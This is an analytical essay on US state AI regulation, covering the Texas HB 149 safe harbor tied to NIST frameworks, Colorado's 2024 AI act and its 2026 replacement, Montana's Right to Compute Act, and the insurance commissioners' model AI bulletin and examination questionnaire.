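A hypothetical company sells tenant-screening software to Texas landlords. At one landlord's request, an employee sets the AI system to give lower scores to applicants from certain countries. Housing law forbids discrimination by national origin, so the company has probably violated HB 149 as well.

1. A rejected applicant complains through the attorney general's website. The attorney general demands information, and the company describes the system's purpose, data and safeguards.
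2. The attorney general concludes that the company broke the law and sends a written notice. If the company removes the setting within 60 days, documents the correction and changes its policies, the state cannot sue. NIST's advice plays no part at this stage.
3. Suppose three applicants have already lost apartments, and the attorney general argues that the company cannot cure that. If a court agrees and counts three violations, the penalty is between $240,000 and $600,000.
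4. The company shows that its compliance staff had found the setting in an internal review before the complaint arrived. It then has to show substantial compliance with a framework. For the AI RMF, its evidence might include an inventory of its AI systems, results of bias tests and the names of the executives responsible.

If the court accepts that evidence, the company pays nothing. If the company first learned of the setting from the state's notice, its internal review does not help, however closely the review followed NIST. The company could still argue that the applicant's complaint was feedback from "another person", a defense that does not require following a framework. If a court accepted this argument, almost any company that someone had complained about would have a defense.

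The example involves an employee who meant to discriminate because the state must show intent under this ban. A company whose system produces unequal results by accident does not need the defense, and a company that set out to discriminate can hardly claim to have discovered it later. The defense is therefore useful mainly to companies where someone intended to discriminate without the compliance staff knowing.

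### What "most recent version" adopts

New York's school regulation uses a static reference, naming one edition of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Ohio and Texas use dynamic references, which adopt whatever text is current. Ohio gives companies one year to comply after a revision. Texas gives no such period, so a company that complies with the profile could fall out of compliance the day NIST revises it. HB 149 also does not specify which version applies if NIST publishes a revision after a company discovers a violation but before the case reaches court.

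Dynamic references may also be unconstitutional. State constitutions give legislatures the power to make law, and a legislature that adopts future editions lets someone else change the law without a vote. The profile is written by a federal agency that Texas voters do not control. The constitutional doubt is stronger for frameworks from private standards bodies, which the Texas wording could also cover. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a delegation of power to a private foundation created to eradicate the boll weevil, a cotton pest, and held that delegations to private bodies deserve stricter scrutiny than delegations to public ones.

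But HB 149 does not require anyone to follow a framework. A NIST revision can change who qualifies for a defense but not what conduct is illegal, so a court would have less reason to object than if Texas had made the profile compulsory.

In August 2026 NIST was still working on the revision of the AI RMF that the White House had ordered, which is meant to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. It has also kept adding to the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

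The instruction concerned the AI RMF, while HB 149 names the Generative AI Profile, so a new AI RMF would not by itself change the text Texas adopted. But the profile would be an obvious next candidate for revision, because its twelve risks include harmful bias, threats to information integrity, and environmental impacts, all close to subjects the White House wants removed. If NIST cut the material on bias, a Texas company could stop testing for bias and still claim to comply with the most recent version, even though HB 149 bans intentional discrimination and Texas legislators would not have voted on the change.

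The title may change as well. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. The order does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite older documents, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. For now, the new term covers the same systems as the existing federal definition of AI.

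By the next day, NIST had renamed its topic page on AI *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), but the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. New documents are starting to use the new term, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft from November, refers to "SI systems". Usage remains uneven across the government. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies still used "AI".

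HB 149 gives the NIST profile's title in quotation marks. If NIST renames the next edition, the attorney general and a company could disagree about whether it is a newer version of the profile Texas named, each arguing for whichever text suits them. A court would probably treat the renamed document as the successor. If it didn't, a company following the new text could still argue that it is another recognized framework.

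### Bills that would reach private lawsuits

HB 149's defense applies only when the attorney general sues. Private individuals cannot sue under the act, but someone injured by an AI product can still sue for negligence or product liability.

Several bills from 2026 would protect companies in those cases too. Fryc lists Illinois SB 3502, Maryland HB 712 and Vermont H 792 as bills that follow Texas, but like Ohio's act, they would limit suits by private people. To gain protection, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red-team test results. A deployer would only need a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

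The data sheet is a difference from Texas, where the attorney general sees a company's records only after a complaint. But "industry best practices" is vaguer than the title of a NIST document, so a judge has even less to measure a company against, although the phrase does avoid the problem of a renamed edition.

### Frameworks as evidence in court

Without a safe harbor, either side in a negligence case can cite a framework only as evidence for the jury to weigh. Under Ohio's act, a defendant can defeat the claim by showing that it conformed to a framework.

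In product liability cases, the injured person has to prove only that the product was defective or lacked an adequate warning, not that the company was careless. Fryc reports that most states still let juries hear whether a product met industry standards, but a minority do not, and cites a 2021 ruling, *Sullivan v. Werner*, as an example. Records showing that a company followed NIST's framework might therefore help it in one state and be inadmissible in another.

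Fryc also suggests that following NIST's framework could decide most such AI cases. That seems too strong, because courts have not settled whether AI counts as a product for this purpose. People suing chatbot companies such as Character.AI are still arguing that it does.

The records can also hurt the company. Manufacturers that met industry standards have still faced punitive damages for dangers they knew about. A company that follows the MAP and MEASURE functions records what could go wrong and how often it does, and a plaintiff can use those records to show that the company knew about a danger. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to limit how thoroughly it looks for risks.

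### Whether safe harbors reward paperwork

The best argument for the Texas defense is that it weakens this incentive not to look for violations, because a company that searches and finds one of its own is better off than a company that never searched. Safe harbors also spare legislators from writing technical standards, which few of them have the staff to do. Ohio's safe harbor adjusts its requirements to a company's size.

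Critics can object that a company can earn the protection through paperwork alone. Because NIST's frameworks set no passing standard, a consultant could write a program that conforms on paper and changes little. Ohio's act partly addresses this by requiring a company to comply with its program as well as write it. Illuminate Education, which promised to encrypt pupils' data but left its backups unencrypted, would probably have failed that test. Texas's requirement of substantial compliance is looser, and the provision doesn't require a company to act on what its review finds.

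Ohio's approach also has a drawback that better drafting would not remove. If hackers breach a company that did everything its framework recommended, its customers lose just as much as a careless company's customers would, but they cannot recover their losses in tort. That may be fair to the company, but the customers had no say in which framework it chose.

The incentive to adopt a framework is probably much stronger in Ohio than in Texas. An Ohio business can face a lawsuit from every customer whose data it loses, so a defense against those suits is valuable. Under Texas's HB 149, the attorney general usually has to prove intent and must first give the company 60 days to correct the problem. A company would therefore have little reason to pay for a risk program for this defense alone. Evidence that Ohio's law changed companies' behavior would not show that the Texas law will.

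The effect is hard to measure even in Ohio, because companies do not register their programs with the state and have no need to claim the defense until someone sues them. The number of court cases is therefore a poor measure of how many companies follow a framework. A better test would survey similar companies in Ohio and in a state without such a law, before and after 2018. It would also have to separate the law's effect from pressure by insurers and large customers, who often demand the same frameworks.

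## Colorado: a risk-management mandate written in 2024 and repealed in 2026

Colorado legislators enacted the kind of risk-program requirement that Texas legislators removed from their AI bill before passing it, but they postponed the requirement and then repealed it before any company had to comply. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on May 17, 2024, nine days after the state House passed it, according to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It was the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, and probably the closest any state has come to making the NIST AI RMF compulsory for ordinary businesses.

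### What the 2024 act required

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected a person's access to education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or their price and terms. A system was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. A program that ranks job applicants for a human recruiter would normally have counted as high-risk.

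Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Unlike the Texas act, it therefore covered discrimination that a company did not intend.

Developers had to give deployers documentation on a system's uses, training data, limitations and testing. Most of the other duties fell on deployers, who had to:

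- run a risk management program;
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- review each system every year for discrimination;
- tell people about the system before it was used to decide about them;
- after an adverse decision, give the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human;
- report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

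Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments if they did not train the system on their own data.

A company that carried out the duties specified in the act gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. In *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon counted the presumption among the act's "strong safe harbors."

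### How the act used NIST's framework

The act required a deployer's risk program to be *reasonable considering* several factors, a looser standard than the alignment with NIST's framework that commentators often describe. The factors were the guidance in the latest version of NIST's AI RMF, in ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI, against which companies can seek certification) or in another recognized framework of equal strength; the deployer's size and complexity; the nature of its systems; and the sensitivity and volume of its data. A small lender that ignored one of NIST's subcategories could argue that this was reasonable for a company like itself, but a lender with no program at all could not make that argument.

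The act also gave a company an affirmative defense if it discovered and cured its violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and if it complied with the NIST and ISO documents or a comparable framework. Texas's drafters seem to have kept the outline of Colorado's defense and loosened both conditions.

The table shows which of NIST's recommendations Colorado's legislators made into duties in 2024, who had to carry them out, and how much of that the 2026 replacement act kept.

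| NIST recommendation | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Define roles and review the risk process regularly (GOVERN 1.5) | Deployers must run and update a program that names its processes and staff | No duty |
| Keep an inventory of AI systems (GOVERN 1.6) | Deployers must publish the types of high-risk system they use | No duty |
| Record a system's purpose, setting and likely impacts (MAP 1.1 and 5.1) | Deployers must complete a yearly impact assessment | Developers must describe intended and harmful uses to deployers |
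| Evaluate fairness and bias (MEASURE 2.11) | Deployers must review each system yearly for discrimination | No duty |
| Let people report problems and appeal outcomes (MEASURE 3.3) | Deployers must offer correction and appeal | Deployers must offer correction and human review |
| Tell affected people about incidents (MANAGE 4.3) | Companies must report discrimination to the attorney general | No duty |
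| Evaluate safety, security, privacy and environmental impact (MEASURE 2.6, 2.7, 2.10 and 2.12) | No duty | No duty |
| Decide how much risk to accept (MAP 1.5) | The legal standard of reasonable care applies instead | No equivalent |

Even the 2024 act made only part of the NIST framework binding. The framework's traits of a trustworthy system include safety, security and privacy, but the act's reasonable-care duty covered only discrimination. It would not have applied if a hospital's triage software missed heart attacks equally often in every group.

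### Where the text came from, and the states that tried to copy it

Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored Colorado's bill, took part in a working group where legislators from many states discussed AI bills. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, had started the group, and the Future of Privacy Forum convened its meetings. The Colorado bill's rules on high-risk systems closely followed those in Maroney's own bill, SB 2. Colorado enacted its bill. Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 in April 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont opposed it and the House never voted on it.

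Connecticut had no experience for Colorado's legislators to learn from. The working group acted as an intermediary, giving them a draft and colleagues who already understood it. The ACLU and Brown University study of copied AI bills would have missed this route because the working group's text was not among its three model texts.

Legislators in other states then adapted the same text. Virginia's HB 2094, which passed in early 2025, covered only systems meant to act autonomously or to be the principal basis of a decision. It also presumed that a system conforming to NIST's framework or ISO 42001 met the bill's related requirements. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025, objecting to the burden on small firms and start-ups. Washington's HB 2157, from 2026, contains a similar presumption. New York's S 1169 is stricter than Colorado's act because it would require independent audits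 and let individuals sue. Neither the Washington nor the New York bill appears to have become law by December 2026.

Maroney's bill failed again in 2025, but Connecticut passed an AI law in 2026, and its duties began on October 1. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) highlights the requirement that employers announcing mass layoffs disclose whether AI was involved.

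### The reversal

Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations. His letter to legislators urged them to "significantly improve" it before it took effect in February 2026, according to an article in the National Law Review. He also objected that the act regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, while discrimination law generally targets deliberate conduct. His description of discrimination law is only partly right, since federal employment law has long allowed claims over practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, both warned that a patchwork of state rules would make it hard to build a strong technology sector.

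A bill to narrow the act failed in spring 2025. In a special session that August, legislators could agree only on a new start date, June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a working group, which published a replacement draft in March 2026. In *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, Boudjalis describes the draft as a shift from governance requirements to disclosure and transparency.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court. Its complaint makes six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI argued that the act would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected to an exemption for AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, arguing that the exemption wrote discrimination into law.

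The United States joined the case on April 24. The Justice Department's complaint focused on the duty to monitor a system's outputs, assess the risk of unlawful differences and correct them. The department argued that deployers facing liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, and would thereby treat people according to race or sex. NIST, another federal agency, recommends monitoring for bias and responding to it. The two positions do not strictly conflict, because the Constitution limits what a state may compel, not what a company chooses to do. But the case shows that turning advice into a mandate can open a legally safe practice to challenge.

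Three days later a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, ordered Weiser not to enforce the act for the time being. Chung was granting a joint request from all the parties, and he did not rule on whether the act was constitutional.

The working group's proposal became SB 26-189, which reached the legislature on May 1. The Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes its bipartisan support as broad. Rodriguez sponsored the replacement too, and both House sponsors of the 2024 act, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, signed on to it.

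### What the replacement requires

The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mentions neither NIST nor ISO 42001, although some summaries say it kept the reference to NIST. It does not require a risk management program, an impact assessment or reasonable care. It also drops the presumption and the affirmative defense, so following a framework no longer protects a company under this law. Complying with the new act is not a defense under other laws.

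The new act covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision about a person, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. It applies to decisions in the same areas as the 2024 act, except legal services. Developers must tell deployers a system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limitations. Deployers must post a notice that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and describe the person's rights, which include correcting wrong data and asking for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

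Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to an employer, whose hiring system selects 60 of the men and 30 of the women for interviews. The employer sends 310 rejection notices, each with an accurate reason, such as a gap in the applicant's work history. No applicant could tell from their notice that men advanced at twice the rate of women. The 2024 act would have required the employer to check for this disparity every year, and to report it if it found unlawful discrimination. The 2026 act does not require this check. The rejected women can still sue under existing discrimination law, but they first have to suspect a pattern.

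Colorado's new law gives people more recourse after an individual decision, but it requires less than the law it replaced for outcomes across a whole group of applicants. It defines human review as review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the available evidence, and doesn't simply accept the system's output. *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), an article from the financial news site PYMNTS, argues that the state has shifted its focus toward real-world outcomes. The reduced requirements for group outcomes make that argument hard to accept without qualification.

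The new act also changed who pays when a system discriminates, requiring courts to divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share. It voids contract clauses that make one party cover the other's liability for that other party's own discriminatory acts, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls a reason to review vendor contracts immediately. The act gives hospitals, creditors, schools and medical device makers exemptions or simpler ways to comply, and it treats insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms as compliant.

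Until 2030, the attorney general must offer a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for enforcement and rulemaking in the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time.

### The rules and the lawsuit

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules before January 1, 2027, the day the act takes effect. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the office took informal comments until July 13, 2026, published a first draft on August 11 and issued a revised draft on October 6. It scheduled a hearing for October 26.

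The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), turned the statute's short phrases into detailed instructions:

- A rejection notice may not blame the company's "internal standards or policies". Naming a credit score and length of employment would be specific enough.
- If the decision depended on a score, the notice must disclose it.
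- Companies must name each source of the data, including individual data brokers.
- No automated system may assist in the human review.
- The company has 45 days to complete a review.
- Where the decision denies someone a basic need such as housing, severely and irreversibly, the draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable, and the company has to prove otherwise.

One provision in the draft's rules on automated decisions would make some of NIST's advice hard to avoid, though the rules don't mention NIST. A deployer violates the act if it cannot explain how the system influenced a decision or accurately give the principal reasons. To do this, it needs records of the system's purpose, which factors drive its output and where it fails, much as NIST recommends under MAP and MEASURE. A company that built a risk program for the 2024 act could reuse much of it to meet this requirement.

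Colorado's draft still incorporates an outside standard by reference. It adopts version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a voluntary standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. Like New York's school regulation, the draft names a single edition. Colorado's officials were evidently willing to name an outside standard, but the accessibility guidelines, unlike NIST's framework, consist of criteria that a tester can mark as met or not met.

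Business groups and consumer advocates both criticized the draft rules at the October hearing. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce credits the department with constructive revisions but argues that the rules still go beyond the statute and that companies will see the final text only shortly before it binds them. Weiser's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replies that such a promise does not bind the office later and gives businesses nothing to plan around. He asks for at least twelve months after publication, a grace period or staged deadlines, and for an estimate of compliance costs.

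The request for more time seems reasonable, given how late the rules are. The claim that the rules exceed the statute is harder to assess as a whole. Crenshaw objects, for example, to a presumption about when a system materially influences a decision. The statute expressly lets the attorney general adopt presumptions on that question, but Crenshaw may still be right that this one is too broad.

The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules, and the August draft gives them some grounds. In one of its examples, a shop's automated system refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a human review. The reviewer confirms that the system worked as intended and that the customer's score was too low, and does not have to look at any other evidence. But the statute defines human review as one in which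 someone considers the relevant, available primary evidence. The example comes close to letting a company answer a complaint about its system by confirming that the system worked as intended.

The act's duties begin on January 1, but enforcement will start later, whatever the final rules contain. Chung's order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and Weiser may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that request. If the state adopted its rules on December 31, for example, xAI would have until January 28. If the court then ruled on March 31, companies could not face penalties for anything they did before mid-April.

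The docket showed no such request by mid-November 2026. If xAI continues the case, it will have to rewrite much of it, because the law no longer contains its main targets, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for diversity. It could still argue that the required disclosures compel speech, but that complaint would be narrower and probably weaker.

### Montana's narrow duty

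In 2025 Montana also wrote the NIST framework into a statute, SB 212, the Right to Compute Act, whose main purpose was to restrain regulation. Under the act, the government may restrict the use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

The act's only AI safety duty requires deployers of AI systems that control a critical infrastructure facility, wholly or in part, to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider the latest version of NIST's framework, ISO's AI standard or another recognized framework. This wording is nearly the same as in Colorado's 2024 act, the law that the industry most wanted to stop, and it lists the frameworks in the same order. The conservative legislature's drafters were probably working from that text or a related one.

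The rest of Montana's act is different. Deployers need the policy only after they deploy the system, and a plan they wrote under federal requirements is enough. The act sets no penalty of its own and does not require an impact assessment or a report to anyone. Few companies run infrastructure with AI, and a power company that already answers to federal regulators might not have to do anything new.

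Montana's duty is still in force, although its law refers to NIST in almost the same words as Colorado's repealed act. The reference itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the repeal. The Colorado act attached it to a duty of care, fixed deadlines and a state enforcer, and applied it to every large employer, landlord and lender.

### Why Colorado gave up its mandate

Business groups argued that the 2024 act would cost too much, and that its costs were certain while any reduction in discrimination was not. A deployer would have needed a risk-management program, yearly assessments of every high-risk system and people who could carry them out, often for software that it had bought and could not inspect. Their argument is plausible, but the act was repealed before it took effect, so nobody had measured its costs or its effect on discrimination. The act also exempted many small companies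 from its most expensive duties and scaled the required program to the size of the company.

Critics also called the 2024 act's terms vague, with some justification, because a company could not know in advance whether its program was reasonable in light of a framework that sets no threshold for compliance. But the replacement also depends on vague phrases, such as "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable", which the attorney general now has to explain in pages of examples. Vagueness probably mattered more in the 2024 act because it was attached to a general duty of care. A company can add a sentence to a notice that may not be detailed enough, but it has no equally simple way to settle whether it has been careful.

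Consumer advocates see the same features differently. They argue that companies must be required to look for discrimination by their software because victims often cannot see it and only the companies have the data to detect it. They can also point out that legislators made large concessions to business before passing the original act, including a presumption of reasonable care and no right for individuals to sue. In their view, legislators gave up a safeguard without testing it. But a required assessment can be as empty as a voluntary one, and an attorney general's office that expects to assign two-fifths of one employee's time to the new law would have struggled to check thousands of assessments under the old one.

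Industry pressure explains more than any other single factor, I would have to say, if the comparison is with other states.

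## Insurance: a model bulletin adopted by state regulators

When Colorado repealed its general AI mandate in 2026, it kept a separate rule that requires certain insurers to run a risk program for their algorithms. Insurance commissioners in 24 other states and the District of Columbia expect something similar, though less detailed, from the insurers they license. They set this expectation without a new statute, by issuing a bulletin that their association had drafted.

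### The commissioners' association

The states are the main insurance regulators in the United States. The chief insurance regulators of the states, the District of Columbia and five territories coordinate their work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), founded in 1871. The NAIC cannot make law, but its committees draft model texts, and its staff maintain the handbooks that state examiners use when they review an insurer.

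A model law takes effect only after a legislature passes it, and a model regulation only after a department puts it through formal rulemaking. Both can take years. By March 2026, only five jurisdictions had adopted the NAIC's 2021 changes to a regulation on annuity disclosures, and none had acted on a 2024 change to a health insurance regulation (NAIC, 2026). A bulletin needs only the commissioner's approval, since it explains how the department interprets existing laws.

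### What commissioners expect of insurers

The NAIC (2023) adopted its model bulletin on December 4, 2023, about ten months after NIST published the AI RMF. Under the bulletin, commissioners expect every licensed insurer to maintain a written program for AI systems that make or support regulated decisions. The program should cover the whole business, from marketing and pricing to claims and fraud detection, and senior managers who answer to the board should be responsible for it. Each insurer decides how strict its controls should be, based on its own assessment of the risk to consumers.

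Under the bulletin, insurers should validate their systems, retest them as necessary and watch for model drift, a decline in performance as conditions move away from the data a model learned from. The commissioners suggest comparing a model's results in use with its results on data held back during development. They set no passing score or testing schedule. They only *encourage* insurers to test for bias and unfair discrimination, which is weaker wording than they use for the written program.

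An insurer remains responsible for software it buys. It should check that a vendor's system will meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer, and its contracts should include audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators, "where appropriate and available". The word "available" matters for a small insurer, which may be unable to get such terms from a large vendor.

The bulletin also lists what examiners may request:

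- the written program, with evidence that staff follow it;
- an inventory of the models behind decisions that could harm consumers;
- the sources and quality of the data used for a particular model;
- test results, including checks for drift;
- vendor contracts and audits.

Examiners may ask about an insurer's AI whether or not it has a written program.

The model bulletin names the NIST AI RMF only once, as an example of a framework that an insurer's program may rely on, "in whole or in part". Following the framework gives an insurer no legal protection. NIST also influenced the bulletin's wording. The bulletin's definition of an AI system follows NIST's almost word for word but leaves out "engineered or", which California kept. Its provisions on model inventories and the responsibility of senior managers also have close counterparts in NIST's GOVERN function.

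### What force the bulletin has

The bulletin is based on five older NAIC model acts and creates no new offense. The acts cover unfair trade practices, unfair claims settlement, corporate governance disclosures, property and casualty rates, and examinations of how insurers treat customers. The model text has blanks where each department inserts its own state's version of these laws.

Suppose an insurer's claims software regularly undervalues repairs to older cars, and the insurer has no written AI program. The commissioner could not penalize the missing program under the bulletin alone, because insurers may show that they comply with the law through "alternative means". The commissioner can penalize the low offers if they violate the state's law on settling claims, and the insurer will have few records to show that it took care. Most large insurers will probably write the program anyway,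 for the reasons Parrillo found that companies follow federal guidance.

The bulletin defines an "adverse consumer outcome" narrowly, as a decision that both harms a consumer and breaks insurance law, so a pricing model that lawfully raises premiums across a poor neighborhood does not produce one.

The distinction between harmful and illegal decisions was also behind a dispute over the word "bias". Insurers may charge a 17-year-old driver more than a 50-year-old because the risks differ. Rating laws forbid *unfair* discrimination, which broadly means charging different prices to people who present the same risk. Trade groups objected that "bias" did not match this legal standard, but the commissioners kept the word, according to AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving 'Bias' in Text* (2023). The objection had some merit, because a model can be statistically biased and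 still set lawful prices.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides* reports that the industry found the final bulletin acceptable, while consumer groups were bitterly disappointed. Advocates called the NAIC's effort "devoid of any guidance". That is too harsh, since the text is quite specific about the records an insurer should keep. But the criticism is fairer when applied to results, because an insurer could keep all those records without learning how much unequal treatment the commissioner would tolerate.

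### Who adopted it, and with what changes

By May 1, 2026, 25 jurisdictions had adopted the bulletin, according to a list from the NAIC (2026). The adoption dates give a hazard for each period, calculated as it was for student privacy laws.

| Period | Jurisdictions at risk | Adoptions | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| July–December 2024 | 38 | 8 | 0.21 |
| January–June 2025 | 30 | 3 | 0.10 |
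| July–December 2025 | 27 | 1 | 0.04 |
| January–April 2026 | 26 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty-one jurisdictions adopted the bulletin in about a year, while California's student privacy law took more than three years to spread to 24. The adopters include conservative states such as Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia and liberal ones such as Massachusetts and Washington. The NAIC lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately because they have their own rules or guidance.

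Most states that adopted the bulletin seem to have changed it little. A National Law Review article, written when almost a dozen states had acted, describes "minor customization". An NAIC representative later said about half the states had adopted it, but that count included adoptions "in full or in part" (Hilton 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*).

Delaware's Bulletin No. 148 is typical. It follows the model and restates the department's authority to demand documents about AI systems, according to InsureReinsure. Connecticut's Bulletin MC-25 adds a requirement that insurers based in the state file an AI certification every year, whether or not an examiner asks. Other states issued the text under a different label. Virginia used an administrative letter and Washington a "technical assistance advisory", which sounds milder than a bulletin.

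### Colorado's regulation and New York's letter

Colorado legislated first, with a 2021 statute that bars insurers from unfairly discriminating through their use of outside consumer data, such as credit or shopping records, or algorithms that rely on it. The statute also required the insurance commissioner to write rules. The first took effect in November 2023, a few weeks before the NAIC adopted its bulletin, and applied to life insurers. It requires them to set up a governance and risk management framework, keep an inventory of their models and report to the state on their compliance. Amendments effective in October 2025 extended the rule to auto and health insurers.

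InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers Adopted* (2024) calls Colorado's regulation more prescriptive than the model bulletin. The two also differ in legal effect, since in Colorado a missing inventory is itself a violation, even if every price the insurer charges is lawful.

New York's Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, has the same legal standing as the bulletin, since it interprets existing law. It covers only underwriting and pricing, but it is much more specific about testing. An insurer should first check whether a system has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. If so, the insurer should establish whether there is a legitimate reason for the effect, and then look for a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose.

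New York's letter suggests several measures, including the adverse impact ratio. If an insurer approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 80 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.80, or 0.75. The letter sets no ratio at which a system fails, but an insurer that calculates 0.75 will have to explain it. The model bulletin does not require insurers to calculate the ratio.

### The examiners' questionnaire

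In 2025 an NAIC working group began drafting the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a standard set of questions that examiners could use to follow up on the bulletin. The group later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to make its purpose clearer. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) notes that it is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four optional parts. Part A covers how many AI systems an insurer has for each use, such as marketing or claims. Part B covers the insurer's written AI program. Part C covers each high-risk model, including its limitations, the date of its last test and any action regulators have taken over it. Part D covers which of 25 kinds of data the models use, including aerial images, social media and voice analysis. Insurers set their own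 criteria for high-risk models, so a company with relaxed criteria will have less to report in Part C.

The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* comes with a statement that its questions about an insurer's program create no new requirements. But the question about AI inventories has become harder to avoid. NIST recommended an inventory of AI systems in January 2023, and that December the NAIC included inventories among the items an insurer's program should address. Regulators now ask for a model inventory explicitly, where the previous version of the supplement only implied the request, according to its summary of changes.

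Eight trade groups, whose members range from health insurers to reinsurers, objected in a joint letter to the plan for a pilot (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC, and RAA, *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, 2025). They called it "voluntary for regulators while compulsory for companies", which is true of insurance examinations in general. Their stronger objection was that a company could face penalties for its answers to an unfinished questionnaire. They asked regulators to use the answers only to improve the tool, and cited three earlier NAIC pilots in which companies had volunteered.

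The pilot began in March 2026 with twelve states. Four of them, California, Colorado, Florida and Louisiana, had not adopted the bulletin, but they didn't need it to examine insurers. Some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them separately, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

Insurers won some changes, including clearer definitions and an instruction that regulators narrow their questions in limited examinations, but not others. At a December 2025 session recorded by the NAIC (2026), the American Council of Life Insurers suggested leaving out algorithms that do not make decisions on their own, but Version 5.0 still counts systems that only advise a human. It also counts, in a separate column, generalized linear models, a statistical technique that insurers used for pricing long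 before today's AI. The working group planned to consider a final version at the NAIC's fall meeting in November 2026.

An exchange at the working group's August meeting suggests why examiners want documents. Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, asked Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, whether written procedures were becoming standard. Imsirovic replied that most of what he learned came from conversations and that he had not seen much documentation. The most consistent answer to his questions, he said, was that a human is in the loop. This is one analyst's impression, since AM Best does not collect such information systematically. But by then nearly half the states had been expecting written programs for a year or more.

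### Vendors and a possible model law

The bulletin reaches vendors only through their contracts with insurers. A second NAIC group is therefore drafting a framework under which vendors of data and models for property and casualty pricing and underwriting would register with regulators. The draft had received 11 comment letters by August 2026, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). Some commenters objected that vendors would have to certify compliance they cannot control. Others doubted that registration would be voluntary if insurers could not freely use an unregistered vendor's products.

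In 2025 the AI working group also asked for views on a model law. Insurers urged it to rely on existing law and finish the examiners' tool first, according to Mayer Brown's *Big Data And Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025). In December 2025, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state legislators, was drafting its own model act on AI.

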